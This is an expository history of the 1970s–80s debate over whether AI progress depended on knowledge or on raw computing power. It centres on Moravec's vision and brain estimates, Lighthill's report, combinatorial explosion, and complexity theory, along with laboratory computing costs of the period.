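# Why the knowledge-based AI mainstream of the 1970s and 1980s discounted raw computing power

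## What was being argued about, and on what machines

In the 1970s and 1980s, most leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believed that progress depended on knowledge and new ideas. They thought someone had to find out what people know when they solve a problem and write it down in a form a program could use. They considered raw computing power, meaning a machine's speed and memory, a side issue. A few people disagreed. The most persistent was Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford University who worked on computer vision. His essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) estimated that computers fell short of the power intelligence required by a factor of about a million. His adviser, John McCarthy, doubted it.

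The two men shared a goal but disagreed about what was missing to reach it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, McCarthy (1978) wrote that the field's ultimate goal was to make computers more intelligent than people, and admitted that it was far off.

### Search, heuristics and knowledge

Most of the programs at issue belonged to symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols, such as facts and rules, and procedures that manipulate them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University set out its central hypothesis in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), proposing that physical systems of symbols can act intelligently and that general intelligence requires such a system. In their account, stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates, and search means generating candidates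 until one passes the test.

A driver crossing a strange city to a destination twenty junctions away, with three roads to choose from at each junction, has 3^20 possible sequences of turnings, or about 3.5 billion. If a program tries them all and each takes a thousand machine instructions to check, a computer that executes a million instructions per second (1 MIPS, in the usual rough measure of the period) needs about forty days. If the destination were only ten junctions away, the same program would finish in about a minute. The number of roads at each junction is the branching factor of the search, and the exponential growth in the number of sequences as junctions are added is the combinatorial explosion.

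A heuristic is a rule of thumb that reduces the number of possibilities to check. If the driver always ignores the road that points furthest from the destination, two roads remain at each junction. That leaves only 2^20 sequences, about a million, which take seventeen minutes to compute. But the rule can also exclude the right answer, since the only good route may begin by heading away from the destination to get around a lake.

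Now suppose that a river divides the city, with a single bridge ten junctions from the start and ten from the destination. A program that stores the map as a list of junctions and roads contains this fact in some sense, but cannot easily use it. A program that stores the city as two banks joined by a bridge can solve two small problems, start to bridge and bridge to destination. It examines 2 × 3^10 sequences, about 118,000, and finishes in two minutes without discarding any route that could work. The form in which a program stores knowledge is called its representation, and changing it here speeds up the search as much as a computer nearly thirty thousand times faster would.

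An expert system solves problems in a narrow field with rules obtained from human specialists. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviews the experts and tries to put what they know into a program. For finding routes through a city, the expert would be a taxi driver, and one rule might be to take the ring road on weekday mornings if the destination is across the river. By McCarthy's account, MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided that its users observed its limitations. It had facts about bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but it had no facts about hospitals or death.

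Limited computing power was part of this picture from the start. Newell and Simon argued that symbol systems have to search heuristically because they can carry out only so many steps in the time available. They set aside machines that could follow every branch of a growing search tree at once, saying that no real computer or person works that way on real tasks. This reasoning is sensible, but it treats intelligence as a matter of choosing well within a fixed number of steps, and it leaves open how much difference a much larger number would make.

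### From general methods to knowledge

From about 1955 to 1968, AI researchers put most of their hopes in the general methods of search and theorem proving (deriving conclusions from stated facts by formal logic). Newell and Simon recalled that in the field's first decade the study of problem solving was almost synonymous with the study of search. Researchers then lost confidence in general methods. In their 1977 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert gave what most of their colleagues saw as the reason: a decade of experience had shown uniform methods to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involve a great deal of knowledge. The British mathematician James Lighthill had already publicly criticised the whole field over the combinatorial explosion in a 1973 report. Researchers turned to programs that held a lot of specific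 knowledge about one subject, and to general schemes for organising such knowledge. One such program was DENDRAL, which Stanford chemists and computer scientists built to work out the structure of molecules.

Four centres matter most here. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stanford had McCarthy's AI laboratory, where Moravec worked, and a separate group around Edward Feigenbaum, which produced DENDRAL and MYCIN and trained Douglas Lenat. Carnegie Mellon had Newell and Simon, Raj Reddy in speech recognition, and Hans Berliner in computer chess. Donald Michie was the leading figure at Edinburgh, the main British centre.

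Minsky and Papert supplied the terms for this change of direction, power strategy and knowledge strategy, in a 1974 passage that Goldstein and Papert quote. The power strategy was to look for a general increase in computational power, and the knowledge strategy was to look for better ways to express, recognise and use particular forms of knowledge. The power strategy included new kinds of computer, but also better theorem provers and better methods of searching trees, because all of these were meant to bring a uniform gain whatever the subject. Grouping them together meant that ten years of disappointment with general algorithms could count as evidence against better machines, which nobody had tried in the same way.

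### A laboratory computer in 1975

Most serious work in Lisp, the main programming language of AI, ran on the PDP-10, a computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. McCarthy and Minsky had both advised on the design of its predecessor, the PDP-6. Bell, Kotok and colleagues (1978), in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10*, gave average speeds and prices for the successive processors:

| Processor | First delivered | Speed (MIPS) | Price of processor |
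|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 | 1964 | 0.25 | $120,000 |
| KA-10 | 1967 | 0.38 | $150,000 |
| KI-10 | 1972 | 0.72 | $200,000 |
| KL-10 | 1975 | 1.8 | $250,000 |

So "1 MIPS" is a round number for a PDP-10. Moravec used it for the KA-10, which by these figures ran at less than half that speed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he remembered the period as one of million-dollar computers stuck at 1 MIPS.

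The price he remembered is about right. Stanford University's *SUMEX Annual Report* (1975) lists every purchase for a PDP-10 that served medical AI projects, including DENDRAL and MYCIN. The KI-10 processor cost $178,500, and its 256K words of memory, a little over one megabyte, cost about $289,000. The National Institutes of Health paid roughly $970,000 for the whole system, including disks, tape drives, terminals and network connections.

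Nobody had such a machine to himself. Under time-sharing, many people worked at terminals connected to one computer, and its operating system ran their jobs in turn, for half a second each in the earliest version. Jobs that did not fit into memory waited on disk. Because people spend most of a session reading, typing and thinking, each user could have the illusion of owning a large computer, as long as not too many wanted an answer at once. At peak times on weekdays in 1975, between five and ten jobs were waiting for the Stanford medical machine, and its users noticed the delay when about four or more were waiting. After the system's own overhead, each job then got roughly 60,000 to 120,000 instructions per second. Over a typical month, the DENDRAL project used 46 hours of processor time in 728 hours of connection, and MYCIN used 10 hours in 186. Both got less than four minutes of computing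 for each hour at the terminal, partly because users paused to think.

People, especially students, adapted to slow responses by working at night. Doctors could not, and Stanford University worried that the delays would discourage them from using the programs at all. The university made more processor capacity its highest priority. A KL-10 processor would cost about $150,000 and roughly double the throughput.

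McCarthy's laboratory was better equipped in some ways and more crowded in others. The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Facilities* (1975) lists a KA-10 and an old PDP-6 with some 524,000 words of memory between them, 86 terminals, four television cameras, two robot arms and a remote-controlled cart. According to SAILDART, an online archive of the laboratory's files, the first PDP-6 had only 65,536 words, and users reserved their share of memory with a virtual currency. The laboratory expected a KL-10 early in 1976, and photographs in the Computer History Museum's *PDP-10 testing* (1976) show McCarthy working with the PDP-10 that year.

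Moravec estimated that a vision program in interpreted Lisp would run 10 to 100 times slower than one in hand-written machine code, but Lisp let researchers develop ideas quickly. Memory was a harder limit than speed. A PDP-10 program used 18-bit addresses, so it could refer directly to no more than 262,144 words. MIT's *LISP Machine Progress Report* of 1977 names programs that already had difficulty fitting into that space, and predicts that intelligent systems able to converse in ordinary language might need five or ten times as much.

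MIT's remedy was a single-user computer. Greenblatt (1974), in *The LISP Machine*, proposed to build one for about $70,000 and promised that it "runs the same speed at 3pm as 3am". Its designers cared about hardware and worked hard to get it, but they wanted each researcher to have a whole processor about as fast as the PDP-10's, with room for larger programs. That might give one user ten times as much computing power at a busy hour, while Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase.

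### Three claims about hardware

A researcher who "discounted hardware" might have held any of three views. The sufficiency claim is that the computers of the day were already fast enough for human-level AI, given the right program. The futility claim is that faster computers would bring little progress by themselves. The priority claim is that the field would gain more by spending effort and money on ideas and knowledge than on faster computers.

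Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting another. A person may believe that a brilliant program would run on a PDP-10, and also that a machine a thousand times faster would let a mediocre program succeed sooner, which is sufficiency without futility. Someone else may think that human-level AI needs a thousand PDP-10s and that nobody yet has a program worth running on them, which is futility without sufficiency. A laboratory director can reject both claims and still spend the budget on programmers, because manufacturers will build faster computers anyway.

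In his 1976 reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy accepted sufficiency outright. He thought that present computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also saw "no guarantee" that current ideas would produce either one, even with a billion times the processing power. This leans towards futility, though doubting that speed will be enough is weaker than predicting that it will achieve little. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed, which is hard to reconcile with a firm priority claim.

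Goldstein and Papert conceded that AI needed some improvement in speed and memory, especially for vision and speech, but they thought the fundamental difficulties lay in representing large amounts of knowledge. They supported this view by arguing that a very young child already has the necessary biological hardware, and that what the child gains afterwards is knowledge. This argument shows what to add once the hardware is adequate, but it cannot show that a PDP-10 is adequate, because the child starts with a human brain.

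Each claim also needs different evidence to settle it. An estimate of the brain's computing power, such as Moravec's, is relevant to sufficiency only if a machine must do as much computing as a brain to be as intelligent. It is not relevant to futility, which can be tested by running existing programs on faster machines and seeing whether they do anything new. Priority depends on prices and on what faster computers were coming anyway. In 1975, doubling computing speed for Stanford's medical projects cost about $150,000, and MYCIN's grant for the year was $124,000.

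## The claim that AI's computers were a million times too slow

Moravec's estimate grew out of his work on robot vision at Stanford, where he was writing a program to steer a cart around obstacles using pictures from a television camera. Moravec (1978) reported in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a popular version of his essay, that the program took several minutes to process each picture, although he had written it to compute as little as possible. A change to the program often showed its effect only after tens of pictures, so testing one took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a run would have lasted days or weeks. One of them was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which needed hardly any new code.

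### The vision estimate

To find out how far short the PDP-10 fell, Moravec compared it with the human visual system. Physiologists had worked out what some layers of neurons near the retina do. Each layer performs a simple operation, such as picking out edges or detecting motion, at every point of the image at once. He treated the whole visual system as a deep stack of such layers and counted the operations.

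The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took the image to have a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the neurons that perform one simple operation, so he assumed that each image goes through a thousand operations. The eye can process about ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

For the computer, Moravec chose an operation that subtracts from each pixel the average of its surroundings, which brings out fine detail. On a PDP-10 with no other users, a tightly hand-coded program took at least ten seconds to do this to a 256 by 256 pixel picture. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times larger and would take 160 seconds, so keeping up with the eye would take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec then divided by ten to allow for the computer's versatility, since a program can skip operations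 where they are not needed. He did not derive this factor. He rounded the result down to 100,000 machines for vision alone.

The timing is the most reliable of these numbers, because anyone with a PDP-10 could check it. Assuming hand-coded programs favours the computer, as most AI researchers worked in slower languages. The image size and the ten images a second are rough, but probably not wrong by a large factor. The weakest assumption is the depth of a thousand operations. Moravec knew something about the retina but very little about the cortex, so he had to assume that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina throughout its thickness. If only a hundredth of that thickness computed that intensively, the gap of 1.6 million would shrink to 16,000.

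Even with the cortex left out, the PDP-10 was too slow to match human vision. Applying a single retinal operation to a million-pixel image ten times a second would take 1,600 PDP-10s. One PDP-10 could apply one operation to one small picture every ten seconds. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that these computers could not see the way people do. It is weaker evidence against McCarthy's hope that they could see well enough by some other method, and it provides little evidence about tasks such as medical diagnosis. In the 1978 version, Moravec applied his figure of a hundred thousand to a million specifically to abilities for which the nervous system has special wiring.

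### The whole brain

Moravec's second estimate covered the whole brain and used information theory. He measured a device's power by the variety of states it can reach in a given time. If it can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log₂N / t bits per second. A rock has zero power because its next state is entirely predictable.

In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many instruction sequences lead to the same result, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 8.5 million, which Moravec rounded up to 10 million. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He called this about a million times the PDP-10's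 power, though his figures give four million.

He admitted that his assumptions about neurons could be disputed. The measure is a bigger problem, because it counts variety rather than useful work. Forty billion coins, each flipped a thousand times a second, would score as high as the brain. The second estimate therefore adds little to the first.

Both calculations compare the brain with a PDP-10 running a program, and Moravec noted that this accounted for much of the gap. If someone could rewire the processor's 100,000 or so switching devices for each new task, the devices could in principle deliver a trillion bits per second, one fortieth of his figure for the brain. In 1978 he guessed that the parts of a single PDP-10, rebuilt as special vision hardware, might be enough to match the visual system. But every task would require an enormous amount of design work. He preferred to connect many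 cheap processors that people could program in ordinary languages.

Moravec later recalled that his first rough figure for the brain, in the early 1970s, was a trillion operations per second. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he made a new estimate based on the retina. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the retina's edge and motion detection, and scaled this up by the number of neurons to 10 trillion for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion.

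The retinal part of the calculation hardly changed. One retinal operation would have needed 1,600 PDP-10s in 1976, or 1.6 billion instructions per second at his round figure of 1 MIPS each. The uncertainty was in scaling up from the retina to the brain, where two reasonable methods differed by a factor of ten. But both of the later figures widened the gap. Ten trillion operations per second is ten million times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer.

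### Why more power should help

Moravec had separate arguments that faster computers would lead to better AI.

Moravec began with evolution. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a simple animal with a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses solve problems. He described a film in which an octopus repeatedly probes a corked bowl with a lobster inside, goes back to its lair, and finally returns to pull out the cork. Birds learn some tasks better than most mammals do, using parts of the brain that mammals lack. He concluded that intelligence cannot depend on one very unlikely design. He also noticed that abilities increase with the number of neurons, from about a thousand in a slug to a million in a bee, a billion in animals whose eyes form images, and a hundred billion in those close to human intelligence.

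This makes it plausible that many designs work once there are enough neurons. It does not show how quickly engineers can find one, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to do it. The evidence about octopuses was also thin, coming from television films and a few controlled experiments.

Moravec argued that finding the best possible arrangement of components usually requires searching a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Evolution and engineers avoid this search by building small parts first and combining them into larger ones, which is much faster but uses more components than necessary. If the same is true of intelligence, the first intelligent programs will waste a lot of computing, and a program efficient enough to run on a PDP-10 will come later, if at all. Moravec accepted that something as capable as a person but far smaller and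 more efficient was presumably possible, but he saw no reason to expect people to find the most efficient design first.

Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but achieving it was extremely hard without a light and powerful engine, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly, and people learned most about aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes to improve. The analogy works for methods that get better when they run faster. A poor wing produces more lift at higher speed, but a faster computer would not have given MYCIN any knowledge of what a hospital is.

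Moravec answered that researchers would learn faster, even if a given program did not. They could test competing schemes that had been too slow to run, and the results would suggest improvements. They could also leave more of the work to the machine, for example with compilers that take a lot of computing time to produce efficient code. They could then use these better tools to build still better ones.

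Moravec's own cart is a good example, though it does not entirely support his claim. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) reported that the finished system needed 10 to 15 minutes for each short move, even on a lightly loaded KL-10, and covered three to five metres an hour. In *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, Moravec (1981) reported that it completed several 20-metre courses in about five hours each. At that pace nobody could run many experiments. But the thesis also discussed a flawed outdoor run, and Moravec thought that sensors for steering angle and wheel rotation would have removed the main source of trouble, which would have taken better hardware on the cart but no extra computing.

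### "Known brute force solutions"

Moravec claimed in the 1976 essay that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that existing machines were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore had to look for methods that needed less computation, he wrote, "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

He did not list the solutions, but elsewhere in the essay he wrote that he could hardly wait for a machine that searched game trees and proof trees and processed live television. Games and proofs fit his description well. A chess program can try every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, and would play perfectly if it ever finished. A theorem prover can generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one. He may also have had robot planning or vision in mind. A planning program can try every sequence of actions in a model of the room, and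 a vision program can compare a picture with every known object seen from every angle.

All of these problems have the generator and the test that Newell and Simon required for search. Nobody knew how to write such a test for understanding a story or holding a sensible conversation. Moravec's "most AI problems" was therefore an exaggeration, unless he meant to count a simulation of evolution.

A brute-force method may also take too long to finish even on a machine a million times faster, as an exhaustive search of chess would. Moravec could reply that an incomplete search is often good enough. His 1978 version mentions a Northwestern University program that won the 1977 Minnesota Open chess championship on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used.

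Moravec rejected all three of the mainstream's claims about hardware, but his arguments were not equally strong. He supported his case against sufficiency with numbers, at least for vision, and his case against futility with the argument from experiment and his experience with the cart. His case against priority was the weakest. He urged AI researchers to follow physicists and meteorologists in demanding more computing, but he did not estimate how much progress a dollar spent on processors would buy compared with a dollar spent on programmers. He expected falling prices to close the gap in about ten years, which a laboratory director could take as a reason to wait. He called speed an essential ingredient but never claimed it would be enough alone, and he also expected progress to come from steady improvements and occasional insights.

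### Others who said so in print

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soon made a similar argument to Moravec's. *Strategic Computing* (1983), its plan for a large programme in machine intelligence, described current machines as "far too slow" for vision in real time. One university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre of corridor, and would have needed about a thousand times as much computing power to move at walking pace. The planners estimated that the long-range goals for a self-driving military vehicle would require a trillion operations per second.

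They called this a millionfold improvement. But they also put the best reasonably priced machines at just under 100 million operations per second, so the improvement needed was closer to ten thousandfold. A factor of a million would be right for a 1-MIPS laboratory computer. Elsewhere in the chapter, they asked for only 10 to 100 billion operations per second for the vehicle's vision. The estimates were rough, but even the lowest was hundreds of times the 30 to 40 MIPS they gave for the most powerful conventional computers.

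Other researchers wanted more power in order to use knowledge. Fahlman's (1980) *Design Sketch for a Million-Element NETL Machine* proposed a parallel computer of about 7,000 chips that would search a large store of facts and draw simple conclusions from them. Hillis's (1981) *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)* has a section headed "Our Machines are Too Slow". Daniel Hillis, then a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory, pointed out that a conventional computer often takes longer to find a fact when it has more facts to search, so programs become slower as they become smarter. AI programs of the day used a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that were needed in seconds. With a few million facts, he wrote, they would take years.

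This was awkward for anyone who saw knowledge as an alternative to computing power, because if Hillis was right, a research programme that succeeded in collecting knowledge would soon need far more power to use it. He wanted to give each item of knowledge its own simple processor, a million in all, so that search time would no longer grow in proportion to the amount stored.

Like Moravec, Hillis blamed the way computers used their components. In his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), he estimated that the brain performed 10^13 switching events per second and that the transistors of a large computer could perform 10^18. But about 97 percent of the computer's silicon was memory, and nearly all of it sat idle at any moment. He also conceded that part of the problem was that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. Hillis did build the machine, but he said in a later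 interview for Web of Stories that it had still been a thousand to a million times too small for intelligent behaviour to emerge from a network of simulated neurons.

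## Combinatorial explosion as an argument against faster machines

Moravec thought that a machine a million times faster would transform AI. Many of his colleagues believed it would not, because if the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of a problem, a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems. The best-known version of this argument came from someone outside the field, James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics who was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge.

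### Lighthill's diagnosis

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with replies from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). British funders then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

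Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines intended to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. It included programs that played chess, stacked blocks on a table or otherwise imitated a human ability without doing a useful job. He thought A and C had made respectable but disappointing progress, and B had failed.

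Many AI researchers thought their own work did not fit this scheme. McCarthy (1974) wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the field's main scientific activity was to study information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, proposed in his reply that B should stand for basic research.

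Lighthill blamed one general cause for the disappointments, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He meant that a program organising a large store of knowledge for itself has to consider the possible ways of grouping the items. There are about 160,000 ways to choose three facts out of 100, and about 166 million out of 1,000. So adding knowledge to a program can make the explosion worse, unless someone also tells it which facts belong together. Yet Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when their designers used a lot of detailed knowledge about the subject, and he praised DENDRAL for this reason.

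Lighthill applied the argument to computing power when he discussed the early hopes for theorem proving. He reported that those most involved now emphasised the power of the combinatorial explosion in "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase ...". That claim concerned one kind of program, but he went further in a televised debate in 1973. The BBC's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence.

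AI researchers did not think Lighthill had told them anything new. McCarthy replied that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. Sutherland agreed that AI workers had known about the problem for years. He thought computers could not become intelligent just by running huge searches, and added that "it would be a dull subject indeed" if they could. Finding such a solution scientifically uninteresting is a matter of taste, but anyone who shared that taste had a reason to avoid brute force even where it worked.

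### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Suppose a search has b options at each step and goes d steps deep, so that there are b^d sequences to examine. A computer k times faster can examine k × b^d sequences in the same time. If this lets it reach a new depth D, then b^D = k × b^d, and the gain is

D − d = log k / log b.

A millionfold speed-up therefore adds 6 levels to the search when the branching factor b is 10, and about 3.9 when b is 35, a typical figure for chess. The gain does not depend on the original depth. A program that could look 4 steps ahead gains as many levels as one that could look 40 steps ahead, and a second millionfold speed-up adds no more than the first.

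Richard Karp, who began working on such problems at IBM around 1960, gave another example in his Turing Award lecture, *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness* (1986). A travelling salesman wants the cheapest tour that visits every city once and returns home. With 20 cities, a computer that checks a million tours a second would need more than a thousand years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would finish in about 17 hours, but it would need almost ten thousand years for 25 cities. Karp and his colleague Michael Held found a way to rule out large groups of tours without examining them, and solved problems with up to 65 cities.

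Reducing the number of options at each step of a search can help much more than using a faster computer. If a heuristic halves the options at every step of a search 20 steps deep, it divides the number of sequences by 2^20, or about a million, which is as large as Moravec's whole hardware gap. In a search 40 steps deep, the same heuristic divides the number by about a trillion. This is a good reason to look for heuristics before buying a faster computer, at least for problems that require a deep search.

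The calculation assumes that the heuristic never throws away the right option. If it does so once in 20 steps on average, and there is only one solution, that solution will survive all 20 steps only 36 percent of the time. In his reply, Roger Needham of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, gave an example of a sensible rule that is not always reliable: to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go to London first.

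Needham also mentioned a general result that Lighthill had overlooked, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem. It shows that a search can leave many routes unexplored and still be guaranteed to find the shortest one, as long as its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. But someone has to supply a good estimate for each new kind of problem, and Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

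Better heuristics also make faster computers more useful. When b is 10, a millionfold speed-up lets a search go 6 levels deeper. If a heuristic reduces b to 5, the same speed-up adds 8.6 levels, and if b falls to 2, it adds almost 20. In a search, speed and knowledge therefore each make the other more useful, although Minsky and Papert's distinction between a power strategy and a knowledge strategy made them look like alternatives.

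The formula also doesn't show how useful an extra level of search is. Four more levels may be of little use to a theorem prover whose shortest proof is fifty steps away, but they double the search depth of a program that can search only four moves ahead.

### Where the argument applies

All of this concerns uniform, exhaustive search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Many other computations benefit far more from speed:

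| Task | How the work grows | What a millionfold speed-up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering an image of n pixels | n | A million times as many pixels |
| Matching n men with n women at the lowest total cost | n³ | 100 times as many people |
| Searching n steps deep with 3 options at each | 3ⁿ | 12.6 more steps |
| Searching n steps deep with 35 options at each | 35ⁿ | 3.9 more steps |
| Trying every tour of n cities | (n − 1)!/2 | 24 cities instead of 20 |

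The matching problem is another of Karp's examples. It has n! possible pairings, a number that grows faster than an exponential, but a good algorithm finds the one with the lowest total weight without listing them all. A huge number of possibilities therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard.

Moravec's estimate for vision belongs in the first row because the computation his filter needed grew in proportion to the number of pixels. The combinatorial explosion is therefore irrelevant to this part of vision, and by his figures a millionfold speed-up would have been more than enough for it. Lighthill himself mentioned a British company, Image Analysing Computers, that was successfully selling machines to measure metal grains and blood cells in television pictures. The company used conventional programming, and he cited it as competition that AI had failed to match.

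Recognising objects takes more than filtering. Sutherland explained that a picture of a real scene always produces some lines that are not edges and misses some real edges. A program needs to know which shapes are possible to decide which lines to accept. If 50 lines are doubtful, there are 2^50 ways to accept or reject them, about a thousand trillion. A faster computer would therefore have removed the obstacle of filtering, but researchers would still have had to find a way to avoid searching all these combinations.

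An unfinished search is also more useful for some problems than for others. A theorem prover that stops before it finds a proof has usually produced nothing of value. For the travelling salesman problem, Karp described methods that start with any tour and keep making small changes that shorten it, until no small change helps. They do not guarantee the best tour, but they often find a good one, and a faster computer can try more starting points. Chess programs also use incomplete searches, choosing a move after looking a few moves ahead and evaluating the resulting positions. Lighthill's remark about computing power applies much better to theorem proving than to these problems.

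Lighthill listed limited computer power among the reasons researchers had kept their robots to chessboards and tabletops with coloured blocks. He called it "most discouraging" that telling everyday objects apart took so much computer time, even when the objects had very different shapes and the background was fairly clear. He also noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough to run Terry Winograd's MIT program, which could hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks. He thought the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider subject.

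He therefore rejected the sufficiency claim while accepting something close to the futility claim. These positions are consistent, but he never separated the failures caused by combinatorial explosion from those caused by slow machines. For example, he counted slow image processing against the whole enterprise of building robots, though better hardware could have sped it up.

None of his critics took up this point. Sutherland and Donald Michie both wanted PDP-10s for British researchers, but mainly because the American laboratories had written their programs for it. Michie called access to this software "the over-riding consideration". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, objected only that Lighthill attached more importance to the brain's hardware than to its software.

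McCarthy came close to arguing for faster computers in his reply to Lighthill, who had written that the knowledge in a chess program lay in the formula it used to judge positions. McCarthy answered that programs usually made mistakes because they failed to examine a line of play, and less often because they misjudged the final position. A faster computer could have examined more lines, but McCarthy thought that programs needed to choose their lines better, and that playing at master level would probably require recognising general patterns on the board.

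### The physical limit and Dreyfus's objection

Others had argued before Lighthill that faster machines would not overcome the combinatorial explosion. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that quantum theory limits all data processing to about 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of computer. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could have processed about 10^92 bits since the Earth formed. Bremermann cited Minsky's estimate that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties in theorem proving and pattern recognition.

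If the conjecture is right, nobody will ever play perfect chess by trying every sequence of moves. But the conjecture has no bearing on whether a millionfold speed-up would have been useful in 1976. By Moravec's measure, a PDP-10 processed about 10 million bits per second. A machine a million times faster would still have fallen short of Bremermann's limit for a single gram of matter by a factor of about 10^34.

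In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people avoid combinatorial explosion altogether. Without checking the pieces one by one, a chess player notices that a rook looks undefended, and only then works through particular moves. Dreyfus wrote that all existing chess heuristics either excluded some moves that might be good or left the risk of exponential growth. He saw the same danger in programs that recognised patterns by checking lists of features, because telling similar, complicated patterns apart requires many features.

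Dreyfus distinguished simple formal tasks, such as checkers, from complex ones, such as chess. Checkers has few kinds of move and captures are compulsory, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead, which was enough to play well. A chess program could not look that far ahead, and Dreyfus thought that this difference in degree amounted in practice to a difference in kind. But the boundary depends partly on the computer, since a faster one can thoroughly search some problems that a slower one cannot. Dreyfus accepted that only experiments could show how far "newer and faster machines", better programming languages and clever heuristics would move the frontier, but the slow progress of the previous few years made him suspect that the limit was near.

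The Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Wang had a better algorithm for this part of logic, so his success is not evidence for brute force, but it does show that a systematic method can beat heuristics when the problems are simple enough.

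### Complexity theory

In the early 1970s, computer scientists began to explain why no one had found a fast method for some problems. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto studied tautologies, formulas that are true whether or not the statements in them are true, such as "It is raining or it is not raining." The obvious way to test a formula with n statements is to try all 2^n combinations of true and false. With that method, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more statements in the same time.

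Cook proved that a fast test for tautologies would give fast methods for a very large class of problems, roughly those whose proposed solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Because people had tried and failed to find fast methods for many of these problems, he regarded his theorem as strong evidence that tautologies are hard to recognise. But he had no proof, and could not even find a series of examples that forced the Davis–Putnam procedure, an existing test, to take exponential time.

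In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972), Karp proved that a fast algorithm for any one of many classic packing, routing and scheduling problems would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

Lighthill and Dreyfus had argued from the failures of methods already tried, while Cook and Karp gave a reason to expect that undiscovered methods would also fail, at least on the hardest cases. This strengthened the argument against relying on speed, but it was just as discouraging for anyone who hoped a clever enough program would always find the exact answer. Nobody in the Lighthill volume mentioned Cook and Karp's work.

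Their results also concern the worst case and exact solutions. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Karp (2010), in an introduction to a reprint of his paper, recalled trying in the mid-1970s to explain why heuristics so often found nearly perfect solutions to problems that were hard in theory. He analysed simple heuristics on randomly generated problems, but could not show that such problems resembled those that arise in practice. He wrote that the success of heuristics was still a mystery.

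Human intelligence must depend on easier cases and approximate answers too, because a brain has limited computing power and faces the same combinatorial explosion. People plan journeys and recognise faces without examining every possibility, so a machine should not have to either. The explosion is a good reason to think that a much faster PDP-10 running the programs of 1973 would not have become intelligent. But it does not show how much computing a good program would need, which Moravec was trying to measure.

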